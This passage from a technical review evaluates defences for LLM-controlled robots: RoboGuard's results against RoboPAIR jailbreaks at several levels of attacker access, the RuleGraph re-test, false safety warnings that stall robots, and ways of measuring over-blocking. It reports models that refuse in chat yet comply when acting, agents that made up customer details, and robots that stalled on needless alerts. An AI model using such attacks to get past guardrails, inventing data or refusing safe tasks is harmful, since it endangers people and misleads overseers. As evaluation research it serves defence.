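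Certified robustness is a proof that no input change within a stated limit can alter a model's output by more than a stated amount. Such proofs exist for single images, but a task is a long series of images. If a certificate guarantees that an attack moves each action by at most 1 mm, the arm could still drift by 22 cm over 220 steps, and it would then see images that it would not have seen without the attack. Liu, Guo and colleagues list extending certification from single frames to trajectories as an open problem in their August 2026 survey.

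*CertVLA* (2026), which appeared the same month, offers a partial answer, a certified bound that holds for a whole trajectory under certain conditions. It assumes that the attacker can alter only a limited area of the image, so it doesn't cover a spotlight that changes the entire image. Defences that make this assumption typically cover parts of the image with masks, chosen so that at least one mask hides the whole altered area, and check whether the model's actions agree. *CertVLA* relates each certified action to the one the model would choose with the attack erased, and extends this to whole runs by calibrating over complete episodes. It guarantees task success only if the robot also completes the task with pairs of masks in place. It offers no protection if the action the robot would take without the attack is itself dangerous.

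*Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* proves an upper bound on how well any vision-language-action model can combine skill with resistance to altered inputs. The bound is loose for current models, according to the paper, and doesn't predict what a particular model will achieve.

### What training adds to an outside check

Training can prevent mistakes that a safety filter lets through, such as handing over the red ball instead of the blue one. A robust VLA should also produce fewer movements that a filter has to correct, which matters because some filters leave tasks unfinished when they intervene often. The training adds no computation while the robot runs. Guo and colleagues measured about the same time per episode for RobustVLA as for π0, while BYOVLA took about 50 times as long.

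Training may also protect KNOWS, the filter that uses the VLA's attention to tell the target from the obstacles. Xu and colleagues found that their patches drew OpenVLA's attention from the relevant objects to the patch, which could mislead such a filter.

The outside limit remains necessary because robustly trained models still fail some tasks. The OpenVLA that Xu and colleagues retrained failed about two-thirds of its tasks under the EDPA patch, and success rates don't show where the arm went when it failed. Watanabe and colleagues measured how far the arm strayed from its normal path. Under the worst spotlight, the SmolVLA with all colours varied strayed up to 64 cm in some failed episodes, compared with 115.5 cm for the undefended model.

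Robust training teaches the VLA to choose the same action when someone disturbs its inputs, but not to refuse harmful instructions. The trained VLA may therefore carry out a clearly worded harmful instruction more reliably than before. Stopping that instruction still requires a plan check or a refusal by the planner. None of the studies of altered inputs described here tested a robustly trained VLA together with a safety filter under attack, so it is not yet known how many of the filter's interventions the training would make unnecessary.

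## Testing the defences against attackers who adapt

The usual measure of how well a guardrail stops harmful instructions is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that end in the harmful behaviour. An ASR is hard to interpret without knowing what the attacker knew and how many tries they had. RoboGuard has some of the most detailed published attack results, because its developers tested it against attackers with four levels of inside knowledge and a rival team repeated part of the test in October 2026.

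### Why the attacker should know the defence

A non-adaptive attacker prepares the attack without access to the guarded robot. In RoboGuard's tests, RoboPAIR refined its prompts against the planner alone, and Ravichandran and colleagues then tried them on the robot with RoboGuard in place. The refinement favoured prompts that made the planner comply, but not plans that RoboGuard would accept, so a plan that got through did so by luck.

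An adaptive attacker refines the attack against the guarded robot and learns from each rejection. This is the more realistic case for a product on sale, because a buyer can try requests at home for weeks, and RoboGuard's design, safety rules and system prompt are all public. Testing only with old attacks measures how well the guardrail works against people who don't know it exists.

Even without an adaptive attacker, guardrails for text can do much worse on new prompts. Young (2025) tested ten guardrails in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, and the one with the highest overall accuracy fell from 91.0% on public benchmark prompts to 33.8% on new ones.

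### What each attacker could see

Ravichandran and colleagues gave RoboPAIR four levels of access. At every level the attacker had a general description of how RoboGuard works, and after each attempt it received some feedback:

| Level of access | Feedback after each attempt |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Whether RoboGuard accepted the plan |
| Gray-box, world model | The verdict and the robot's map |
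| Gray-box, guardrail | The verdict, the safety rules, the formulas with the specification writer's reasons, and a verdict on each action |
| White-box | All of the above |

The survey by Liu, Guo and colleagues defines these names differently. Its white-box attacker can read a model's weights, gradients, training data or internal representations. RoboGuard's white-box attacker saw the specification writer's output but not the inside of GPT-4o, so it would be a gray-box attacker under the survey's definitions. The survey also describes a system-level attacker, who can access the robot's internal messages, network links or credentials. None of RoboGuard's attackers had that access.

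### RoboGuard's own results

The benchmark has seven harmful behaviours: detonating a bomb near people, blocking an emergency exit, finding a weapon, knocking a shelf onto someone, entering a keep-out zone, secretly watching a person, and running into one. Ravichandran and colleagues wrote ten phrasings of each and tried each of the 70 on three simulated maps (small indoor, large indoor and outdoor), which makes 210 trials per attack. Where a behaviour made no sense outdoors, they substituted a similar one, such as blocking a road instead of an exit.

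| Attack | Access to the guarded robot | ASR without RoboGuard | ASR with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | None | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Fixed template | None | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR | None | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR | Black-box | – | 2.5% |
| RoboPAIR | Gray-box, world model | – | 2.9% |
| RoboPAIR | Gray-box, guardrail | – | 3.8% |
| RoboPAIR | White-box | – | 5.2% |

The planner, which also runs on GPT-4o, refuses plainly harmful direct requests by itself. Wrapping the request in a fictional story with a fixed template gets past most of these refusals, but RoboGuard then stops nearly everything that gets through. Even against the white-box attacker, the attack success rate is about 94% lower than RoboPAIR's 92.3% on the unguarded robot.

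According to the RoboGuard paper's abstract, the attackers' success rate fell from over 92% to "below 3%", and according to its conclusion this holds even in adversarial settings. But the two attackers who could read RoboGuard's formulas succeeded 3.8% and 5.2% of the time. The rate rose with each step in access, as expected if the information helps. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that RoboGuard may still be susceptible to a strong adaptive attacker, and a buyer should take 5.2% as the result.

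An average over seven behaviours can also hide one that RoboGuard handles badly. The 5.2% is 11 successful attacks in 210 trials, with 30 trials for each behaviour. If all 11 came from one behaviour, RoboGuard would have failed on it more than a third of the time and stopped every attempt at the other six. The published table gives only the overall rate, but the known trouble with hammers and with rules about order suggests that the successes were not spread evenly.

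GPT-4o also filled almost every role in these tests: planner, specification writer, attacker and the judge that scored the attacker's attempts. If GPT-4o tends not to recognise a certain object as dangerous, the specification writer may omit the constraint and the judge may fail to notice the harm. If the judge's scores also decided which attempts counted as successes, these missed harms would make the reported ASR too low.

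On the physical robot, a Clearpath Jackal, the team tested five phrasings of each of seven harmful behaviours, for a total of 35 prompts. RoboPAIR's non-adaptive attacks succeeded with all 35 when RoboGuard was off and with none when it was on. Nobody has published an adaptive attack on the physical robot, whose map changes as it drives and whose actions an attacker might learn from.

Ravichandran and colleagues attribute the better result on the Jackal to the harder scenes they could build in simulation. That may be true, but the trial is too small to show a difference. If the true attack success rate on the Jackal were the 2.3% found in simulation, 35 attempts would produce no successes about 44% of the time.

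### How much the numbers could vary

The RoboGuard paper gives a standard deviation with each rate, such as 5.2 ± 0.7%. This describes how much the results varied between groups of trials. It does not say how far the true rate could be from 5.2%. For that, a reader needs a confidence interval, which is a range of true rates that fit the observed count reasonably well. For x successes in n trials, with p̂ = x/n and z = 1.96, the Wilson interval, which works well for small counts, is

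[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

Eleven successes in 210 trials give an interval from 2.9% to 9.1%, assuming the trials are independent. They aren't quite independent, because each prompt appears in three environments and ten prompts describe the same behaviour, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

A measured ASR of 0% does not prove that the true rate is zero. If the true ASR is p, the chance of seeing no success in 70 independent attempts is (1 − p)⁷⁰, which is 5% when p = 4.2%. A guardrail that lets through one attack in 24 would therefore still have a one-in-twenty chance of stopping all 70. For the 35 prompts on the Jackal, the same calculation gives 8.2%. These are one-sided upper limits, and the two-sided formula above gives slightly higher ones.

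Some of the published rates also don't match a whole number of successes in 210 trials. The rate for direct requests is 0.2%, for example, but a single success would be 0.48%. The averages may include repeated runs. The counts below are rounded to the nearest whole number.

### Whether a separate test agrees

*Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* reports the October 2026 re-test. The paper mainly presents RuleGraph, a competing defence that checks a plan against its safety rules in several stages. The RuleGraph team ran RoboGuard's 70 prompts once each, with GPT-4o in every system, on a map built with the same mapping software as the Jackal's. A language model labelled the outcomes, and people checked the labels. The adaptive attacker received the same kind of feedback as RoboGuard's white-box attacker.

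| Test | Attacker | Successes | ASR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ravichandran and colleagues | Non-adaptive | About 5 of 210 | 2.3% | 1.0–5.5% |
| RuleGraph team | Non-adaptive | 4 of 70 | 5.7% | 2.2–13.8% |
| Ravichandran and colleagues | White-box | 11 of 210 | 5.2% | 2.9–9.1% |
| RuleGraph team | White-box | 7 of 70 | 10.0% | 4.9–19.2% |

Both rates in the re-test are about twice the original ones, but the intervals overlap considerably. By Fisher's exact test, if the true rates were equal, the chance of a difference at least this unlikely would be about 23% for the non-adaptive attacks and 17% for the white-box ones. The original test and the re-test therefore don't contradict each other, although with only 70 prompts the re-test could easily have missed a real doubling.

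One result in RoboGuard's own paper makes it more plausible that the original test and the re-test agree. In the office building alone, where Ravichandran and colleagues tested the writer's reasoning, the complete RoboGuard had an ASR of 4.3%, equivalent to 3 successes in 70, compared with 4 in the re-test. Much of the gap between the original average and the re-test may come from the scenes included in that average, since an outdoor map with fewer hazards gives an attacker less to exploit.

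The rise from 4 successes to 7 within the re-test is also weak evidence, since a difference of three prompts could easily be chance. The non-adaptive attack also succeeded on 7 of 70 prompts when a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, replaced GPT-4o in RoboGuard and the other systems, so a newer model in the guardrail did not obviously help.

RuleGraph let through none of the 70 attacks in either the non-adaptive or the adaptive test, but with so few attacks, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 4%. Against the adaptive attacker, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 0 and 7 successes only about 1.3% of the time. Without adaptation, the gap between 0 and 4 could be due to chance. The RuleGraph team also has an interest in its rivals' failures, and it attacked its own defence, which few teams work as hard to break as an outsider would. The team doesn't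 claim that RuleGraph can prevent every attack.

The team also tested longer instructions that mix harmless and harmful steps, and 9 of 97 harmful outcomes got past RoboGuard. In one of these cases, an instruction asked the robot to move a carbon monoxide detector off its outlet, which silently disables it. RoboGuard's writer then produced a constraint requiring the detector to end up on a closet shelf, as the attacker wanted. But the writer should never see the instruction, and it seems unlikely to have derived this constraint from the map alone. The re-test may have passed some of the user's text to the writer. If so, these 97 results are weak evidence of how RoboGuard performs as designed, although they do show what an attacker could gain by reaching the writer.

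### The same guardrail against other harms

Changing the harms changed RoboGuard's score much more. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) attached six guardrails to the same simulated household robot and gave it 300 unsafe instructions from SafeAgentBench, covering ten kinds of risk such as fire, electric shock and poisoning. They disguised the instructions with five attacks, including RoboPAIR running for ten rounds. All the attacks targeted the planner, and none adapted to the guardrail.

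With a GPT-4o planner, harm occurred in 47.74% of episodes without a guardrail and in 23.85% with RoboGuard. RoboGuard did not intervene at all in 82.05% of episodes. When RoboPAIR was the only attack, the rate of harm was 29.35%, compared with 2.3% in the original non-adaptive test.

The paper does not state which rules RoboGuard received. If they were the three rules for an office robot, the writer had to derive constraints about stoves and toasters from "avoid potentially hazardous areas", which it would probably do badly. The comparison is therefore an unfair test of RoboGuard as a product, because buyers can configure it. It still matters for security, because an attacker who knows the rules can choose a harm they don't cover, without inside information about the formulas.

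The size of the improvement is also puzzling. RoboGuard intervened in only about 18% of episodes, so its interventions could have lowered the rate of harm by at most 18 percentage points, but the rate fell by almost 24. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the planner, RoboGuard intervened in about 7% of episodes and the rate fell by 18 points. Wang and colleagues credit RoboGuard's replanning, which sends a rejected plan back to the planner, but this can't explain an improvement in episodes where RoboGuard rejected nothing. Some of the improvement must have another cause, perhaps ordinary variation between runs or the way the framework connects RoboGuard to the planner. Running the same set-up with a dummy guardrail that accepts every plan would show how much of the improvement doesn't depend on RoboGuard's rejections.

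### What these tests leave out

Each attack had only five attempts at the robot, because RoboPAIR ran for five rounds. RoboGuard's developers counted 15 model queries per attack, but the other ten presumably went to the attacker and the judge. Ravichandran and colleagues note that the attacker used between about 20,000 and 53,000 tokens per attack, compared with RoboGuard's 4,300, and describe this as an additional burden for attackers. That burden is very light for anybody who can pay for a commercial model.

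An attacker who keeps trying could succeed much more often than any single rate suggests. If each white-box attack succeeded independently 5.2% of the time, an attacker who ran ten would have a 41% chance of at least one success, and 44 attacks would raise this to 90%. The real figures are probably lower, because a prompt that fails for a good reason will keep failing, and at temperature 0 the writer should produce much the same formulas for the same map each time. Only a test with a larger budget can show how much lower. Counting rejections would help, because a robot that locks a user out after three rejected plans makes a long series of attempts impractical.

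The attackers in these tests also worked only through the user's instruction. They could not change an object's name or position, or place something misleading in front of the camera. Since the failures in the re-test came from wrong formulas, a stronger attacker would try to make the specification writer produce more of them by altering the map. RoboGuard's low ASR applies to people who type requests, and has not been measured for people with access to the building or the robot's software.

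Most of the tests treat each attack as a single episode. A real robot may keep its map, and perhaps a memory of past tasks, from one day to the next. An attacker could plant a false fact on one visit and exploit it on another, with neither visit looking suspicious. Liu, Guo and colleagues found only two studies of attacks on a robot's context or memory among their 58 attack records, and expect the problem to grow as robots acquire long-term memory.

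Finally, RoboGuard's developers and Wang and colleagues both used an old model, GPT-4o from 2024, to write the RoboPAIR attacks. A current model would probably make better use of the formulas that the white-box attacker receives, since working out what a formula permits takes reasoning. Das and colleagues discovered that RoboGuard overlooks unlisted routes by studying its design. Tests should therefore include attacks by people who understand the checker as well as by programs that rewrite prompts.

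Tests of other defences have similar gaps, including those of AuthGuard-R by Chepuri and Srivastava and of motion filters by Bao and colleagues.

### A test protocol

A reviewer could ask for the following before accepting a claim that a guardrail resists attack.

1. **A written threat model.** The developer lists what the attacker can read and, separately, what the attacker can change: the instruction, the scene, the map, the stored memory or the messages between programs. At least one attacker should know the rules and formulas, and at least one should be able to alter the map. The developer also lists the components that have to work for the guardrail to hold, and whether any of them share a model with the planner.

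2. **A frozen guardrail and an outside attacker.** The developer fixes the guardrail's version, rules and prompts before the attack begins. Somebody who did not build it then designs the attacks, using a current model as well as human experts. If the developer repairs a weakness, the attacker starts again, because the old attacks will no longer fit.

3. **Checks on the attack itself.** A failed attack proves little if the attacker was weak. The tester therefore runs the same attack on the unguarded robot and on a deliberately weakened guardrail. RoboGuard without the writer's reasoning would serve, since it let through about three times as many attacks as the complete version. If the attack does no better against the weakened version, the test can't detect weaknesses of that size. A dummy guardrail that accepts everything should leave the ASR unchanged.

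4. **Success at each budget.** The tester reports the ASR after 5, 50 and 500 attempts on the same goal, and continues until it stops rising. Any lockout that the product uses should be active during the test, so that the budget is one that a real user could have.

5. **Enough trials, set in advance.** The developer names the highest acceptable rate before testing, such as 3%, and passes only if the upper end of the interval falls below it. With no successes at all, this takes 99 independent trials for 3% and 299 for 1%, using the one-sided limit. Telling a 5% rate from a 10% rate with reasonable reliability takes about 435 trials per guardrail, six times as many prompts as the re-test had.

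6. **Results for each behaviour.** The report gives counts as well as percentages, separately for each harmful behaviour and each environment, and the worst behaviour should meet the limit too. It also includes some harms that the rules were not written for. Chepuri and Srivastava found that their adaptive attacker succeeded about as often as fixed wording but with different kinds of deviation, so the totals alone would have missed the change.

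7. **Harm counted at two points.** Liu, Guo and colleagues propose separate rates for plans and outcomes. If G is the attacker's goal, pᵢ the plan in trial i and xᵢ the final state of the world, the planning rate is the share of trials in which pᵢ satisfies G, and the execution rate is the share in which xᵢ does. The gap between the two shows how much the guardrail relies on the robot failing to carry out bad plans. People should check a sample of the labels, including attempts that the judge marked as harmless.

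8. **Safe tasks in the same run.** The tester mixes ordinary requests with the attacks and leaves every setting unchanged between them. Otherwise a developer could tighten the guardrail for the attack test and loosen it for the usefulness test.

9. **Three stages of realism.** Liu, Guo and colleagues recommend large tests in simulation, then tests of whether attacks still work through real sensors, and finally a complete robot. For dangerous behaviours, the robot should work inside a safety cage, at low speed and force, with soft targets and an emergency stop that doesn't depend on the software under test. The stage with the real robot needs an adaptive attacker as well, because the Jackal trial had none.

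## Measuring lost task success and over-blocking

A guardrail that rejected every plan would have an attack success rate of zero, but the robot would complete no tasks. RoboGuard's attack success rate is low, but a buyer also needs to know how often it stops or alters safe actions, which researchers call over-blocking. Published tests measure over-blocking much less carefully than they measure attacks. For example, RoboGuard's developers wrote 70 harmful prompts and ten safe ones for their main benchmark.

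### What to count

Over-blocking takes several forms, and each needs its own number:

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Safe tasks refused | Safe tasks the robot declined ÷ all safe tasks |
| Safe tasks altered | Safe tasks the robot finished differently from the request ÷ all safe tasks |
| Interventions per task | Blocked plans, blocked actions and changed commands ÷ all tasks |
| Added delay | Time per task with the guardrail − time without it |
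| Recovery after a block | Tasks finished after at least one block ÷ tasks with at least one block |

Refusals are the easiest to count, but the guardrail doesn't cause all of them. In Wu and colleagues' tests of VIRF, the planner refused 16.5% of safe tasks with no guardrail. A fair test therefore runs every safe task twice, with and without the guardrail, and compares the results task by task as well as in total. If the unguarded robot finishes 90 of 100 tasks and the guarded one finishes 88, the guardrail may have stopped two tasks, or stopped ten and helped the planner finish eight others.

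Guardrails probably intervene more on hard tasks, which fail more often anyway, so a low recovery rate partly reflects the difficulty of the tasks. Alterations matter most for motion filters, which change commands instead of refusing them.

The most common measure, the task success rate (TSR), means different things in different papers. In the motion-filter studies, it includes tasks that the arm completed after knocking something over. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, which introduced the RuleGraph defence, defines it as the share of instructions the robot handled correctly, and counts a full refusal as correct when the instruction contains nothing legitimate. All 70 instructions in the RoboGuard benchmark are of that kind, so a robot that refused everything would score 100%. RuleGraph's 98.57% there means that it properly refused 69 of the 70 attacks,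 and doesn't measure how it handles ordinary errands. The unguarded planner scored 1.43% because it obeyed nearly all of the attacks.

### Ten safe tasks out of ten

Ravichandran and colleagues write that RoboGuard's protection comes "at no cost to the utility of the planner". Their evidence from the physical robot is that all ten safe tasks succeeded with the guardrail on. A guardrail that wrongly blocked a share p of safe tasks would allow all ten with probability (1 − p)¹⁰, which is still 5% when p is about 26%. The result therefore can't rule out a guardrail that blocks one safe task in four. RoboSafe lowered completion on safe instructions by about seven percentage points in its own tests, and a guardrail that blocked 7% of safe tasks would allow all ten 48% of the time.

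The ten tasks were also easy for RoboGuard. They include inspecting a plant, finding somewhere to sit, counting the chairs and working out whether the television is broken. None requires the robot to approach a person or inspect a tool, the actions that RoboGuard's constraints restricted in the published run with three people, a knife and a hammer. One task asks the robot to check whether a door is closed and then return, and RoboGuard's rule about doorways happens to require that return trip. Asking the robot to take a message to one of the three people, or to find the hammer for a maintenance worker, would have been a much harder test.

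Repeating a safe task on several maps or several times adds some evidence, but less than a new task would. The table gives the highest blocking rate consistent with each result at the same one-sided 95% level, first counting every trial and then counting only the different instructions.

| Test | Safe trials, all passed | Different instructions | Bound from trials | Bound from instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
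| RoboGuard, physical robot | 10 | 10 | 26% | 26% |
| RoboGuard, disaster-response rules | 20 | 5 | 14% | 45% |
| Question before the arm moves | 15 | 3 | 18% | 63% |
| RuleGraph | 40 | 40 | 7% | 7% |

The third row comes from *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (Grover, 2026). Grover had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra control a small robot arm and gave it three hazardous household instructions, such as putting a knife in a toy basket, five times each. The model attempted the task in all 15 trials. Grover then showed the model the camera pictures from the start of each trial and asked whether it would carry out the instruction. It declined in all 15 hazardous cases and in none of 15 harmless ones.

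Grover reports a two-sided interval of 0–20% for the false alarm rate and describes its intervals as wide. This one should probably be wider still, because the 15 harmless trials repeat just three instructions, each a version of the hazardous task with a safe object or a safe destination. If the model's answer depends mostly on the instruction, the test contains three independent results, not 15. Grover also tested the model on recorded pictures, not in a running control loop.

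In its own evaluation, RuleGraph fully completed all 40 safe instructions, each with one or more safe parts. This gives the tightest bound in the table. Only RuleGraph was tested on these instructions, so the result doesn't show whether RoboGuard would have done worse.

### One verdict for a mixed instruction

An instruction may contain both safe and harmful requests. The RuleGraph paper gives the example of a robot that is told to put an oven mitt on the counter and leave the oven running with its door open. SafePlan, which screens the whole instruction with a language model, detected the fire hazard and refused both requests. RoboGuard accepted both, because the formula generated for its specification forbade switching the oven off. A guardrail that gives one verdict per instruction must either allow the hazard or block the legitimate request.

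RuleGraph instead tries to separate the two and writes its own plan for the safe part. All of its reasoning comes from language models, in these stages:

1. Before any instruction arrives, a model turns six general principles into rules for the objects and places on the map. The principles cover privacy, property, physical harm, hazardous conditions, damage to objects and clear exits. The rules are conditional where possible. A ban on touching a person while holding a knife leaves the robot free to touch people at other times.
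2. A model matches the instruction's words to names on the map and splits it into chunks.
3. A judge labels each chunk legitimate or illegitimate in the context of the whole instruction. It also looks for chunks that are harmless separately and dangerous together, and removes the smallest group that breaks the combination.
4. The system selects the rules that matter for this instruction and derives a safe goal from the legitimate chunks. Another check asks whether the goal would bring the rejected harm back under different wording. If no safe goal exists, the robot refuses.
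5. The system creates one node for each relevant rule. Each node writes a complete plan for the safe goal, and a judge checks the plan against that one rule. The node revises the plan if it fails, for up to seven rounds.
6. Nodes then merge in pairs. Each merged node writes a new plan that has to satisfy both sets of rules, and the merging continues until one plan satisfies them all.

With n relevant rules, the merging takes at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ levels. Before any judge sees a plan, an ordinary program simulates it and rejects impossible steps, such as picking something up with full hands. The planner must also explain how its plan avoids each harm, but the judge never receives this explanation, so a persuasive argument can't get a bad plan approved. If a node runs out of rounds, the system either revises the goal and restarts the graph, or refuses.

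In one example, the instruction is to put a remote control, two books and a cup on the couch, turn on the television, and balance an open bottle on top of the television. The judge rejects the part about the bottle and keeps the rest. Three rules are relevant, each protecting one object from being hidden or displaced. Three nodes each write a different plan, a fourth combines two of the plans, and a fifth adds the third.

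To test this, the team wrote the Compound set, 97 instructions for simulated homes and buildings. Most mix legitimate requests with one attack, and a minority are pure attacks. The robot has nine skills, such as walking, grabbing, opening and switching things on. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

| System | Harm carried out | Handled correctly (TSR) | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
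| Planner alone | 97 | 0 (0%) | 0 |
| One plan, revised after a judge's feedback | 14 | 18 (18.56%) | 65 |
| RoboGuard | 9 | 16 (16.49%) | 72 |
| SafePlan | 5 | 19 (19.59%) | 73 |
| RuleGraph with a single node for all rules | 2 | 65 (67.01%) | 30 |
| RuleGraph | 0 | 81 (83.51%) | 16 |

The "neither" column combines cases where the robot refused everything although part of the instruction was legitimate with cases where it produced a harmless plan that was incomplete or wrong. The team doesn't report them separately, so the column doesn't directly measure over-blocking.

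The unguarded planner included the harm in all 97 plans. If RoboGuard received the same plans, it could only accept each one and let the harm through, or reject it and lose any legitimate part. Its 16 correct results would then all be pure attacks, and most of the other 72 would be mixed instructions it refused outright. The low score follows from the guardrail's design and the choice of test. It still matters to anyone whose users give long instructions, but it doesn't show how RoboGuard treats instructions that are safe throughout.

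The fifth row is an ablation that replaces the graph with one node that handles every rule at once and leaves the other stages unchanged. Those stages, which split the instruction, judge the chunks and plan towards a safe goal, account for most of RuleGraph's gain, raising the number of correct results from 18 to 65. The graph adds another 16, which is too many to put down to chance, but the difference between two successful attacks and none could easily be luck. A designer with limited computing power could probably start with the single node.

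The RuleGraph team tested its method on instructions it had written to expose the weakness the method was meant to fix. Some of RuleGraph's design choices also favour usefulness in ways an attacker might exploit. Its judge rejects a chunk only on positive evidence of harm, and RuleGraph drops any rule that would make a legitimate chunk impossible. If the judge mistakes a harmful request for a legitimate one, RuleGraph could therefore drop the rule against it. Most of RuleGraph's stages also read the user's words, which RoboGuard's specification writer does not.

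### Costs that grow with the length of a task

Small error rates add up when a guardrail checks every step. Suppose it wrongly blocks 2% of safe steps and the robot gives up after a block. A 20-step task then finishes with probability 0.98²⁰, or 67%, so the guardrail stops a third of safe tasks. At 100 steps it stops 87%. To lose no more than 5% of 20-step tasks, the designer needs a false-block rate of about 0.26% per step. Showing that a guardrail meets this rate would take about 1,170 safe steps with no false blocks.

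If the planner recovers from four out of five false blocks by finding another way, only 0.4% of steps end the task, and the loss over 20 steps falls from 33% to about 8%. The calculation also assumes that false blocks are independent. A guardrail that wrongly bans one room blocks every task that goes there and no others, so fewer tasks fail than the formula predicts, but retrying the failed ones doesn't help.

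Evidence on recovery in long tasks comes mainly from software agents. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, tested agents that handle airline and retail customer requests by calling company databases. They compared a plain agent with one that plans each step and has a verifier check the proposed action. In one version, the verifier also had the company's rules in its prompt. The agent could revise a rejected action, up to three attempts per turn. After that the system carried out the last proposal anyway, which no robot should do, though this happened in only 28 episodes. The study covered 2,970 episodes with two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, and reported three rates:

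- The success rate is the share of tasks that ended with the correct change to the database.
- The safe success rate is the share that did so without breaking a rule along the way.
- The unsafe success rate is the difference between them.

On the airline tasks, GPT-OSS-20B succeeded 22.7% of the time without a verifier and 23.3% with the rule-aware one. None of those successes was safe. For GLM-4-9B, success fell from 28.7% to 25.3% and safe success rose from 0.7% to 4.7%. The verifier therefore caused little loss of task success, but it also led to hardly any safe successes. Agents often broke the rules by inventing customer details. In one case the customer preferred not to give personal information, so the agent looked up a made-up name and postcode, and the database accepted them.

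After an intervention, the agents succeeded in about 21% of cases at best and almost none at worst. Sah and colleagues conclude that the verifier detects violations well but the agent can't find a compliant alternative. Their 94% detection figure is hard to use because they describe it as a share of actions in one place and a share of episodes in another. The low recovery may also be due to the small size of the two models. With Safety Chip, GPT-4 nearly always found a compliant alternative, but the tasks were chosen to have one.

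The clearest drawback was extra computation. The verified agents made 1.6 to 2.2 times as many model calls as the plain agent and used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. Token use grew faster than the number of calls because each call includes the conversation so far, which the planner's and verifier's messages lengthen. Dividing one ratio by the other suggests that the history was about 1.3 times as long on an average call.

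In a rough model where the history grows by c tokens per turn, a plain agent reads about c·n²/2 tokens over n turns. A verified agent with 2.2 calls per turn and a history 1.3 times as long reads about 2.8 times as many. The ratio stays the same however long the task is, but the number of extra tokens quadruples when the task doubles in length. Some tasks also use far more tokens than the average. GLM-4-9B with a verifier used 130,000 tokens on an average airline task and 355,000 on one at the 95th percentile.

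Sah and colleagues varied the number of turns allowed, not the length of the tasks. After five turns, GPT-OSS-20B had completed 16.0% of the airline tasks without a verifier and 9.3% with the rule-aware verifier. By the fifteenth turn the gap had almost closed. On the retail tasks, allowing more than 30 turns didn't help, so the agents were not failing for lack of turns. If a robot planner behaved the same way, the verifier would reduce task success most on urgent jobs.

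Comparable figures for robots are mostly missing. The RuleGraph paper doesn't report how many calls its system makes or how long it takes, but the design allows an estimate. The living-room example needs five nodes, and each makes at least one call to write a plan and one to judge it. The earlier stages add about seven more if each takes one call, for a total of about 17, whereas RoboGuard adds one call for each new set of constraints. A difficult instruction that used all seven rounds at every node would need about 70 calls for the graph alone. Some of these can run at the same time, so the delay would grow more slowly than the number of calls.

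*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies of agents controlled by language models. It compared the reported overhead of six enforcement systems and found no usable number for five of them. None of the 38 studies measured the effect on total task time. The review rates its certainty in the verifier-tax result as "Very Low", the lowest rating on its scale, because the result comes from a single unreplicated study in one narrow domain.

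### When nearly every alarm is false

Attack benchmarks consist mostly of attacks, whereas a robot at work meets very few. Suppose one task in 1,000 is an attack, and a guardrail stops 95% of attacks and wrongly blocks 3% of safe tasks. Out of 100,000 tasks:

| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 attacks | 95 | 5 |
| 99,900 safe tasks | 2,997 | 96,903 |

Only 95 of the 3,092 blocks, about 3%, stop real attacks. Catching all 100 attacks would barely change this share. A hospital robot that does 50 tasks a day would raise about three false alarms every two days and face a real attack every 20 days. An operator who reviews every blocked task may approve a real attack out of habit.

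The guardrail's alarms are more often correct if the planner also makes dangerous mistakes without an attacker. Zhan and colleagues found safety violations in about one in ten of GPT-5.5's plans for long household tasks. If 10% of plans are unsafe, the same guardrail blocks 95 unsafe and 27 safe plans in every 1,000, and 78% of its alarms are correct. The share of unsafe plans matters more here than the quality of the guardrail, so a developer should measure that share on the tasks the robot will do.

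An attacker can also cause false alarms deliberately. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots* (April 2026), Steinberg and Gal studied attackers who can get brief false safety warnings into a robot's audio input but have no access to its software. They tested four vision-language models, each controlling a simulated home robot. Without a defence, the models stopped the robot in 10% to 40% of trials on average, depending on the model. With the five most effective warnings, the range was 45% to 84%.

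The researchers added instructions that told the model how to treat such warnings. The strictest instruction cut the average stopping rate for those five warnings from 67.6% to 11.7%. But on one model, Qwen3-VL-32B, the robot still stalled or raised needless alerts in 98% of trials, because it kept acknowledging the warnings instead of doing its task. The same instruction made all four models respond to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards. Some instructions also caused over-blocking with no attacker present. Qwen gave a disruptive response in 9.8% to 59.8% of ordinary trials, depending on the instruction.

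Steinberg and Gal tested only the model's decisions, using generated images and no physical robot. They conclude that audio should be treated as untrusted input, and that something other than the language model should decide whether a warning is genuine. They suggest checking the speaker's identity before the words reach the model, but haven't tested this. Their results are a reason to include deliberate false alarms in any test of over-blocking, since a guardrail that stops whenever it is unsure could be just as easy to exploit.

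### How much over-blocking to accept

One argument for a strict guardrail is that a user can repeat a refused errand but can't undo an injury. The model controlling the robot also can't be relied on to refuse harmful requests. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) reports that models refused 73% to 84% of harmful requests when they received them as text, but only 18% to 25% when they controlled a robot. On a physical robot, six models refused 18% of 612 harmful trials. An outside check therefore has to stop the harmful actions that the model doesn't refuse, and it may need to be strict to do so.

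A robot that refuses too often may not protect anyone, because its owner will switch the guardrail off or buy another robot. Refusing can also cause harm, for example when a patient is waiting for medicine. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) cites a user study which found that people prefer a robot that tries something to one that refuses.

A simple calculation shows where the two sides disagree. Let a be the share of tasks that are unsafe, d the share of those that the guardrail stops, and f the share of safe tasks it blocks. If an unsafe act costs H and a false block costs B, the guardrail is worth having when

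a · d · H > (1 − a) · f · B.

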